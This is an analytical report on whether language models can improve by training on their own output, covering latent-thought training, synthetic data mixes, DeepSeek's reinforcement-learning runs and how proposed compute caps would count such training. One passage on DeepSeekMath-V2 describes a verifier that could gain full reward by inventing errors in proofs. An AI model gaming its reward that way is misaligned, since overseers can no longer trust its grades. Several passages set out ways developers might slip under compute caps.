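Mathematics web pages often leave intermediate steps for the reader to work out. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) have a model write out these steps, which they call latent thoughts, and then train on the pages with the steps added. Their base model, TinyLlama, has 1.1 billion parameters.

In each round, the current model reads a passage X of about eight sentences, along with the text before it, and writes four candidate thoughts Z. A program gives each candidate a weight

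w = p(Z, X) / q(Z|X)

and selects one at random in proportion to the weights. The numerator is the probability that the model gives to the thought followed by the passage, when it sees only the earlier text. The denominator is the probability of writing that thought when the model can also see the passage. If two thoughts are otherwise alike but one makes the human passage 20 times more probable, the program is 20 times more likely to choose it. A thought that merely copied the passage would make it easy to predict, but the thought itself would be improbable given only the earlier text.

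The human passage therefore acts as a verifier, because a thought has to help predict something a person wrote. This brings an outside signal into the loop without an answer key, and in principle it works for any subject, though a widespread human error would still count as correct. Voting on answers lacks that signal and can reinforce a shared misconception.

The researchers retrained TinyLlama from the same starting weights in every round, on 1.92 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Scores on the MATH competition problems rose for three rounds and then levelled off. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on the MATH training problems before testing it, the gains continued through the fourth and last round. The models also beat one trained on repeated raw text for the same number of tokens. That comparison leaves out the computation needed to generate the four candidates, which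 adds roughly half as much again, and the computation needed to score them.

Without fine-tuning, scores on GSM8K's simpler word problems fell over the rounds, although they stayed above those of models trained on raw text. Loss on general web text also tended to rise. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text weakened the model's understanding of ordinary language, in which case the added thoughts may not be the cause.

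A stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, did help at the start by writing thoughts for 240 million tokens of text so that TinyLlama could learn the format. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the thoughts behind the paper's most striking result. In a separate experiment with 480 million tokens of human text, TinyLlama scored 25.4% on MATH after training with those thoughts, compared with 5.7% after repeating the text and 11.2% after training on 8 billion tokens of fresh text. That is distillation, so it is weak evidence of what a model could do alone. A much larger model at a compute cap could probably write usable first thoughts from instructions, but the experiment did not test this.

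The later rounds are better evidence of self-improvement. In another series of runs, the researchers gave the model new human text in each round, with thoughts added by either the latest model or an earlier, frozen version. The latest model's thoughts gave better results, and the difference grew over the rounds. Both methods began with the same help from GPT-4o-mini, so that help cannot explain the difference.

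### Proportions of human and synthetic text

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compares unfiltered web pages with rewritten pages, newly generated textbook chapters, and mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. It covers more than a thousand training runs, with models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The results depended on both the kind of synthetic text and its share of the mixture.

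| Synthetic share | Rewritten web pages | Generated textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| One third | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets | Beat web text after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds | About as good as one third | Worse than web text |
| All | No better than web text | Much worse than web text |

The best share of rewritten pages settled at around 30%, which happens to match the 29% in the earlier example of a capped developer. Fitted curves suggested that larger models tolerate synthetic text less well, so the best share for a model trained at the compute cap could be lower.

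Yang and colleagues also found that mixtures worked best. Generated documents made up 37.5% of the best training mix in their smaller experiment and 12.5% in the larger one. More generated text lowered accuracy on most of the question sets.

The 5-to-10-fold speedup was measured against training on unfiltered web pages, so part of it may come from cleaning up bad text, which an ordinary filter could also do. Rewriting also takes computation. Mistral-7B, which did the rewriting, has 7 billion parameters. If it reads one token for each token it writes, rewriting uses 2.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token, while training a 1-billion-parameter model on that token uses only 6 × 10^9. Including this computation reduces the speedup to between two- and fourfold.

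Mistral-7B was also larger than every model that learned from it, so these runs had a teacher. But the researchers found that using a rewriting model larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training text. If the rewriter's strength matters little, a developer might get a similar benefit from a model no stronger than the one being trained.

### When text or computation is scarcer

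A common rule of thumb is that training makes the best use of computation at about 20 tokens per parameter. At MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, this gives a model with about 90 billion parameters trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, an eighth of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Developers often train smaller models on more text so that they take less computation to run. Even so, an 8-billion-parameter model at that limit would go through the corpus less than one and a half times.

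Yang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text. Their own method beat 20 passes, which is a much weaker baseline. General text is plentiful relative to the computation allowed under MIRI's limit, so generating documents to stretch the corpus would probably gain little, except in subjects or languages with very little text.

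At Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP, the same rule gives nearly 3 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens, or almost four passes. A model of 300 billion parameters would take far less computation to run, but training it with the whole budget would require 37 passes, close to the point at around 40 where returns from repetition diminish rapidly. In that case human text is scarcer than computation, so a developer could use some of the computation to generate new documents or missing reasoning, though this would not supply facts that nobody wrote down.

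When compute is scarce, synthetic text is worthwhile only if it teaches the model more per FLOP than human text does. Rewriting is the most promising candidate. If an earlier model of the same size does the rewriting, each synthetic token takes 4N FLOP to produce and 6N to train on. If a third of the training tokens are synthetic, the average compute per training token rises from 6N to about 7.3N. A training speedup of more than 22% would then outweigh the added compute, provided the developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the earlier model.

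## Laboratory reports and the stronger models behind "teacher-free" results

Most of the self-training experiments so far used models with a few billion parameters. The best public evidence about larger models comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights and describes how it trained them. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning without any worked solutions to imitate. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about three times MIRI's limit and 1/300 of Aguirre's.

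### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek used GRPO on questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, sampling 16 responses to each. It rewarded correctness using fixed rules, either comparing the final answer with a key or running the code on tests. It gave equal weight to a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. The run lasted 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million responses.

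Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several responses reached 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH problems, it rose from about 55% to 90%. The model also wrote much longer responses and began checking its work, using words such as "wait" and "verify" five to seven times as often.

If the responses averaged 8,000 tokens, generating them and training on them took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% of the compute used to pretrain the base model. MIRI's post-training limit would allow about eight such runs.

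The AIME score may be somewhat inflated because the base model's training text runs to July 2024, several months after the competition. Guo and colleagues removed passages that shared a run of ten words or symbols with test questions, but they acknowledge that paraphrases could have escaped the filter.

Less is known about the training questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of the model, describes their sources as unknown. DeepSeek's report lists about 80,000 reasoning questions by subject. But DeepSeek counts 10,400 steps of 32 questions as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions. The published list may therefore describe a different training run.

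In early trials, reinforcement learning produced no meaningful gain on AIME for models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and their longer responses became repetitive. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved. Experiments on small models could therefore understate what a model at the cap would gain.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Proofs cannot be graded with an answer key, and Lean can only check those written in its own formal language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to grade proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and used its grades to train a proof writer. The team started with versions of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (a later DeepSeek model) and 17,503 competition problems.

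- Mathematicians graded a sample of model-written proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
- A verifier learned to predict these grades. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its grade and s is the mathematician's.
- The verifier could earn full reward by inventing an error in a proof that was flawed for some other reason. Mathematicians therefore graded its criticisms too, and a meta-verifier learned to check whether the alleged errors were real.
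- The generator wrote a proof, then criticised and graded it.

The generator's reward, for a response in the right format, was

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where s is now the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the generator's own grade, and m is the quality of its self-criticism. A generator that writes a worthless proof and admits it earns up to 0.24. If it claims the proof is perfect, it earns nothing. Only a complete proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

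In each round, the researchers improved the verifier, then trained a generator starting from the verifier's weights. The next verifier started from a model that combined both skills. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new graded examples. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure graded the proofs instead of the mathematicians. It collected many criticisms of each proof and gave full marks if the meta-verifier confirmed none of them.

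Repetition makes this procedure more reliable than a single reading. If the verifier detects a flaw 10% of the time, 64 independent readings will all miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, the procedure labels proofs with that flaw correct and trains the next verifier to accept them. Shao and colleagues found that the automatic grades agreed well with experts' judgement, but they give no figures.

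Mathematicians also graded the final model's competition proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These scores took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 criticisms of each, and could write up to 512 revisions in each of 16 rounds.

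The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in single attempts at 91 other problems, but its own verifier graded the attempts, an arrangement that favours a generator trained to satisfy that verifier. The researchers do not publish the generator's scores for each training round, so it is unclear whether the gains were levelling off. Still, the project is good evidence that a developer can extend self-training beyond short answers without a stronger model, if experts first teach the verifier what a good proof is.

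### Specialists as teachers of the same size

A compute-capped developer can also make its own teachers. It uses reinforcement learning with a checker to train separate copies of one base model in mathematics, programming and web search. Each specialist then writes solutions in its subject, and a fresh copy of the base model learns from all of them. The teachers have the same number of parameters as the student, but each is stronger in one subject because of its specialist training.

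In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the specialist evaluates every token. Training reduces the average of

log π_student(token) − log π_teacher(token)

over the student's own text. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, that token contributes log 10, or about 2.3. The student gets feedback on each token instead of one verdict on the whole response. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 report from Xiaomi, which releases open-weight models, as an example of on-policy distillation.

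DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, with the help of a teacher of the same size. To make the teacher, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, which human annotators and another DeepSeek model had made more readable, and then applied reinforcement learning. The teacher wrote about 600,000 reasoning samples, which DeepSeek filtered for correctness and combined with 200,000 samples of other kinds. DeepSeek then trained the student, which was the original base model, on this collection and applied a final round of reinforcement learning to produce R1.

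| Test | R1-Zero | Teacher | Student | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1444 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Preferred responses (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.3% | 28.2% | 24.9% | 30.1% |

The student slightly outperformed its teacher in mathematics and programming, probably because it learned only from solutions that had passed a check. But from R1-Zero to the final R1, the AIME score rose by only two points. The largest gain was in how often a judge model preferred R1's responses, and the training for that used preference data as well as the model's own solutions. Factual knowledge did not improve, as expected when training adds no new facts. DeepSeek built these stages mainly to make the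 model readable and useful, though, so they are a weak test of how far repeated rounds could raise its reasoning scores.

### What a stronger teacher adds

DeepSeek also compared self-training with distillation on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with an answer key, the model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. Another copy, trained to imitate the 800,000 samples from R1's development, scored 72.6%. Learning from a stronger teacher therefore produced a score about 26 points higher than self-training did. Guo and colleagues conclude that surpassing human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning.

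Because the difference is so large, even a little hidden teaching could change the interpretation of a self-training result. The table lists what is known about outside help in the main experiments.

| Experiment | Starting model | Earlier training | Other models used | What judged the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random weights | None | None | Rules of the game |
| Self-play pretraining | Random weights | None | None | Interpreter and the learner's own progress |
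| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Web pages and e-books, including answers from OpenAI models | None reported | Answer keys and program tests |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Includes fine-tuning on mathematics and code | None reported | Verifier trained on experts' grades |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 models | Text partly written by larger Qwen models | None reported | Python |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 base models | Text partly written by earlier Qwen models | None in the loop | The model's majority vote |
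| DiagEvo | Qwen3 base models | As for R-Zero | A post-trained Qwen3 diagnosed errors | The model's majority vote |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Proofs from a 671-billion-parameter prover | Four models, for filtering and formatting | Lean |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | Random weights | None | A small model paired related documents | No check of correctness |
| Latent thoughts | TinyLlama | Web text and code | GPT-4o-mini wrote the first thoughts | How well a thought predicted human text |

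Only AlphaZero, which plays board games, and the tiny networks in self-play pretraining used neither human text nor other models. Every experiment that ended with a capable language model started from a model trained on human text, and often on other models' text too.

### Help inside the loop and before it

Self-Guided Self-Play used the most helper models. Bailey and colleagues first used a 7-billion-parameter prover to discard easy theorems. They then had Kimina-Prover-Preview, which is built from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, try to prove each remaining theorem and its negation. They removed theorems whose negation it proved, since those were false, and theorems it proved in more than two of eight attempts. They drew 5,000 of the rest at random, and GPT-5 mini rejected 1,677 of these as unprovable, which left 3,323.

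These filters made the score easier to interpret and saved the solver from wasting attempts, but they supplied no proofs. GPT-4.1 mini came closer to teaching, because it wrote 2,048 examples of well-formatted ratings to train the guide, the copy of the model that scores new theorems. Before this training, the guide used the right format only 54.7% of the time. The examples may also have taught it something about which theorems deserve high ratings. But the guide as a whole made little difference to the final result, so GPT-4.1 mini cannot explain much of that result.

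A teacher contributed more to the starting model. DeepSeek fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter prover on proofs that the 671-billion-parameter version had produced during reinforcement learning. The smaller model had therefore already learned from the larger one when it eventually solved more of the training theorems.

The small Qwen models have a similar history. Alibaba, their developer, reports that models with up to 72 billion parameters generated part of the pretraining text for Qwen2.5, and that Qwen2.5 models did the same for Qwen3. Alibaba also distilled the smaller post-trained Qwen3 models from larger ones. R-Zero used the base versions, which were not distilled this way but were still trained on the synthetic text.

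The later gains are still real. R-Zero raised a Qwen3 model's average score by six points, and no teacher was involved in that step. But it is hard to predict what self-training would do for a model that had never learned from a stronger model's output. Training on a larger model's text may have given the student skills that it uses only occasionally, which self-training could then bring out. A model trained only on human text might have fewer of these skills.

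Stronger models can also supply the problems. Google's AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems in Lean, used a fixed Gemini model to write related practice problems, according to Bailey and colleagues. Gemini didn't need to be the better prover for this to help, so calling it a stronger teacher would be misleading. But AlphaProof didn't have to learn to write its own problems, a task at which many self-play systems fail.

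### AI-written text on the web

A developer can receive help from stronger models without intending to. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. But it found that some pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and acknowledged that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly.

Guo and colleagues do not estimate what share of V3-Base's pretraining text came from stronger models, but a small share could matter. They distilled R1 into six smaller models using about 805,000 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, equal to 0.03% of V3-Base's pretraining text. If one in 3,400 tokens on the web came from a stronger model's solutions, a base model would be trained on as much of this material as the distilled models were in one pass. Scattered web answers would teach less than selected solutions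 with full reasoning, so the comparison shows only that a share too small to notice could still teach a model a lot.

For the same reason, the share of web pages written by AI models is a poor measure of this help. A model would learn almost no mathematics from a million machine-written product descriptions, but it might learn a good deal from a few thousand pages of correct solutions. Programs that detect AI-written text also make mistakes, especially when people have edited the text.

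As a useful control, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The web could not yet have contained that model's solutions. The trained version scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. A large gain therefore did not require copying a reasoning model. The control does not rule out help from older models such as GPT-4, whose answers had been online for more than a year. It also qualifies the earlier finding about size, since this model had only 7 billion parameters, though its extra training in mathematics may have made up for that.

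AI-written pages can help a new model, but they can also harm it by repeating earlier models' errors. Filtering reduces these errors, but the best filters often rely on models, as FineWeb-Edu's did. The survey of self-improvement by Yang and colleagues describes DCLM, a project in which model-based filtering mattered most to the quality of the training text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered text scored 64% on MMLU with 40% less computation than the previous best.

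Under a cap, this kind of help could outlast the models that provided it. Even if governments destroyed every model above the cap, those models' answers would remain in web archives and on private disks, and new models would keep learning from them. If nobody had ever exceeded the cap, the only model-written text on the web would come from models at or below it.

### Four explanations for one gain

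R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could come from self-generated data, a better training algorithm, more computation or ability acquired from stronger models. The published results do not show how much each contributed.

Computation clearly played some part, since accuracy jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in the run. But longer or repeated attempts are not enough on their own. GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the same AIME with single attempts and only 13.4% with a majority vote over 64. R1-Zero had learned to use the extra tokens by training on its own responses. The algorithm used an answer key to select which responses the model learned from, so the contributions of the self-generated data and the algorithm are hard to separate even in principle.

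Whether a model's ability came from stronger models is easier to test. A developer could pretrain a model only on text from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and use no filter or judge that had learned from a larger model. One copy would then train itself for several rounds, while another trained on more human text with the same amount of computation. If the first copy's lead on new problems kept growing, stronger models could not be the reason. MIRI estimates around a million dollars per run, which a large laboratory or a government could afford.

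## What the rules of proposed caps would permit

The number of rounds of self-training a capped developer could run depends on what the cap counts. If each model has its own allowance, a developer can train a long series of models, each on data generated by the one before. If a model's total includes the computation used to generate its training data, the allowance may run out after a few generations. None of the proposals forbids self-training by name, but they differ in how they count its computation, and MIRI's would also restrict research into new methods.

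### What counts towards the limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, and its examples include "iterative self-play". The limits apply to each run separately. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers throughout training, so generation is arguably part of the run. But if a model generates a large dataset and the developer trains on it a month later, generating the dataset changes no parameters, so the definition doesn't clearly cover that step.

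The draft has no explicit rule for adding up successive post-training runs on one model either. Every run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so they could still object to an obvious series of runs. An earlier draft, *Article IV* on the If Anyone Builds It website, treated 30 days of silence as approval. Developers would also have to hand over all training data before a monitored run begins. Self-play creates its data during the run, so inspectors would have to rely on the code, the starting problems and copies of the model saved during training.

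Aguirre's appendix to *Keep the Future Human* counts every digital computation that could have changed a model's output. The count goes back through training and data preparation to any models that produced the data, and stops where a person has significantly changed the input. The count also includes samples that a program discards, because the program might have kept them if they had come out differently. If a developer trains several models and a person chooses one, the rejected models do not count.

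The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not cap training compute, but a future cap could borrow the EU's detailed rules for counting it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), if a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The guidelines exempt the computation used to generate data that anyone can access, since it may be impossible to tell that data apart from other public text. As worded, this exemption would let a developer exclude the computation from its total by publishing the dataset.

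| Computation | MIRI | Aguirre | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on generated data | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating the data | Unclear if done outside the run | Counts | Counts unless the data are public |
| Samples that a program discards | Unclear if done outside the run | Counts | Counts unless the data are public |
| Training the model that wrote the data | A separate run | Counts | Does not count |
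| Training a reward model | A separate run | Counts | Does not count |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer reuses | A separate run | Counts | Counts |

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, with specific exclusions. They warn that self-play blurs the boundary between computation that counts and computation that doesn't, because it relies heavily on the kind of computation a model performs when people use it. They also expect any fixed definition to encourage training methods that technically comply but defeat its purpose.

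### How much self-training fits

Self-Guided Self-Play, the theorem-proving experiment, generated about 6 billion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model. Generating and training on all of them would take

8 × (7 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^9) = 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

This is an upper estimate because the model trained on only some of its output. It is 3% of the amount at which monitoring begins and 0.3% of MIRI's post-training limit, so about 300 such runs would fit within that limit. At the speed MIRI assumes for 16 H100 chips, the whole experiment would take about six hours. The real time would be longer because generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does. The run would still not need an inspector's approval.

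A model with 70 billion parameters uses 5.6 × 10^11 FLOP to generate one token and train on it. Within the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, it could generate and train on about 180 billion tokens. That is enough for 22 million responses of 8,000 tokens, four times as many as DeepSeek sampled for R1-Zero. If the developer kept only one in ten generated tokens for training, it could train on about 55 billion. If generation did not count toward the limit, it could train on about 240 billion.

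Whether a training run would be legal can depend on which estimate of its compute is used. In a joint post, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at one-fifth of its base model's pretraining compute, which would be about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than six times MIRI's post-training limit. The earlier estimate of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, based on the number of responses DeepSeek reported, is well within the limit. The higher figure is almost certainly too high as a count of operations, because it would require responses averaging about 400,000 tokens, but the run capped responses at 65,536.

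### When a model inherits its predecessor's computation

Aguirre's general definition counts any computation that could have changed a model's output. This includes the training of a predecessor of any size that supplied the model's data, because different training would have given the predecessor different weights and therefore different data. In one of Aguirre's examples, however, a distilled model's total includes the training of "the larger model" that supplied its data. If legislators copied this example without the definition, the training of an equal or smaller predecessor would not count, and self-improvement relies on such predecessors.

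Suppose a developer trains k models in sequence, each from scratch with the same computation c, and each after the first on data generated by the one before. If generating the data takes little enough computation to ignore, the last model's total is k × c, so each model gets only 1/k of the cap. For the last model to match a single model trained with the whole cap, the better data must make its training k times as efficient. Data passes from one model to the next k − 1 times, so each new dataset must multiply efficiency by k^(1/(k−1)) on average.

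| Generations | Computation for each under a 10^24 cap | Efficiency gain needed per handover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^23 | 2.0 times |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 times |
| 5 | 2 × 10^23 | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 10^23 | 1.3 times |

The two- to fourfold net speedup from rewritten web pages would justify one handover, but the model that rewrote the pages was larger than the models trained on them, and there was no second round. Gains of 30% at nine successive handovers would be a much stronger result than any published so far.

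The generations don't have to use equal amounts of compute. A developer could use a tenth of the cap on a small model that writes data and the other nine-tenths on its successor. Counting predecessors' compute toward a model's cap would therefore discourage long successions of full-sized models but still allow one good round of self-improvement.

Under the European Commission's rules, the compute used to train a model does not count toward the total for a successor trained from scratch. MIRI's compute limits also treat training the two models as separate runs. Ten generations at 10^24 FLOP each would cost around ten million dollars based on MIRI's cost estimate, which many companies could afford.

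Inheritance would be difficult to enforce. DeepSeek's annotators edited some of R1-Zero's solutions to make them more readable, and Aguirre's appendix does not define how much editing is "significant" enough that the original model's compute no longer counts. Under a literal reading, one unedited web page written by a much larger model could add all of that model's training compute to the total. Nobody can trace the origin of every page, so regulators would probably have to ignore AI-written text below some minimum share.

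### What a total leaves out

Even an accurate compute total counts every FLOP equally. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had further training in reasoning and used more compute per answer. Accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on the hardest MATH problems. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and thinks the same amount of further pretraining would have made little difference. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1-high was built on GPT-4o, so the comparison is only suggestive.

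Other inputs may not appear in the total. Epoch AI points out that developers can use a lot of computation to train reward models. They can also use models to filter data or write whole practice environments, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2, and rules for counting synthetic text do not clearly cover these uses.

Self-training can also be small enough to escape notice. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30%, whereas R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about 0.4% of the compute used to train its base model. Another EU test applies to people who modify an existing model when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance.

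In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommended that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They based this on evidence that fine-tuning significantly improved performance, by about 2%, once it used 14.4% of that compute. A run like R1-Zero's, which made the model far better at mathematics, would not count under their rule either.

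### Restrictions on new methods

MIRI's compute limits would allow a long succession of models, so its research rules matter more for self-improvement than the limits do. The agreement's technical body would keep a list of approved techniques, and runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only those. MIRI explains that monitored runs could use algorithms that existed before the agreement, and that inspectors would flag newer algorithms as products of illegal research.

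GRPO, training on majority votes, and self-play between a proposer and a solver are already published and would be old enough to qualify, though the technical body would still have to approve them. The agreement's definition of AI methods includes generating and selecting data, so a new way to choose practice problems could need approval, as a new network design would. For example, no monitored run could use the kind of learning guide that Bailey and colleagues think the hardest theorems need if nobody had developed one.

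An approved method can still produce new data indefinitely, because its code stays the same while the problems change every round. If a model writes its own training environments, as in SPADE, regulators would have to decide whether each new environment is data or a training method.

Smaller runs are exempt from the whitelist but not from the research restrictions. These cover improvements that would significantly raise general capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed to get there. The technical body would classify such research as prohibited or as controlled, meaning that governments monitor it. An earlier version, *Article VIII* on the If Anyone Builds It website, covered any method that improved the capability or efficiency of frontier models. The newer, narrower wording would probably permit a method that adds two points to a mathematics score.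 However, researchers often can't tell how much a method will help until they try it on a large model.

Research on specific applications such as drug discovery would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. A system that only proves theorems might also be allowed. But training in one subject can improve performance in others, as when DiagEvo's mathematics training raised scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

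MIRI's researchers call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend it as necessary. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. They are especially worried about future methods, such as a successful form of self-play, that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference (running a trained model), because such methods could arrive with little warning.

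To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. Tracking them would be less effective against self-play, because an experiment like Self-Guided Self-Play needs only a few chips, so people outside those companies might be able to run one. The agreement's researchers estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

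### Useful assistants or a weakening cap

MIRI says it chose its thresholds to give the world the most advanced AI possible without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. Self-training could serve that aim by making assistants more reliable, and so able to complete far more long tasks, without a larger training run. This would reduce what society gives up by accepting a cap, and perhaps also the temptation to break it. Self-training would not keep an assistant's knowledge current, but developers could do that by training on new human text within the same limits.

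The case against permitting self-training starts from MIRI's description of the cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data quality available before the agreement. An approved self-training method could satisfy the whitelist and still produce better data than anyone had when the agreement took effect, which would fall outside the gamble's assumptions.

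A fixed cap also restricts less as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve in a little over six years what takes 10^27 today. A model trained under MIRI's cap would then match what Aguirre's cap allows now. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly under a cap, because researchers could no longer test ideas in very large runs. Self-generated data could offset part of this slowdown.

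Both arguments can apply to the same improvement. Greater reliability in long programming tasks helps a software company and also makes a model better at AI research. MIRI's researchers say that if a capped model became good enough to speed up AI research substantially, governments would need more invasive measures to control how people use trained models, as well as limits on training. The small-model experiments, in which gains levelled off or reversed, make such a speed-up look less likely under MIRI's cap. They are much less reassuring about Aguirre's cap, which allows far larger models.

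### Possible remedies and their costs

Both proposals allow the thresholds to be lowered. Under MIRI's, the head of the technical body could lower them immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. To offset a threefold annual gain in efficiency, the thresholds would have to fall to a ninth of their original level after two years and an eighty-first after four. By then the monitoring threshold would be about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in roughly two hours. MIRI's researchers warn that if efficiency keeps improving, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

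Lower thresholds also bring more models under regulation. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Raising the threshold suits a rule that selects models for scrutiny, but a cap meant to hold capabilities below a fixed level would need to fall.

*Test capabilities.* MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly but notes that nobody can measure them until a model exists, when it may be too late. Self-training eases this problem somewhat because each round produces a working model that inspectors can test before the next round begins. Under the agreement, they could also order a pause if they found worrying abilities. But tests can miss abilities that a model shows only rarely. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in a thousand attempts, testers would need thousands of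 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing a success, and one more round of training might make success routine. Thorough testing after every round could therefore use more compute than the training.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators account for a compute saving of up to tenfold when a developer builds on an earlier model. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, that developer might then be allowed only 10^23 FLOP for the next model. A flat tenfold reduction would be simpler than tracing all of a model's ancestors, but it would be far too strict for a developer that gained little from the earlier model. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates of savings come from experiments designed for other purposes.

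Epoch AI suggests regulating companies or particular applications instead of relying so heavily on the compute used to make each model. For instance, a yearly limit on a company's total training compute would include every generation without anyone having to trace the data. But it would also penalise a company that trains many unrelated models, and several companies could get around it by taking turns, each training one generation and passing its data to the next.
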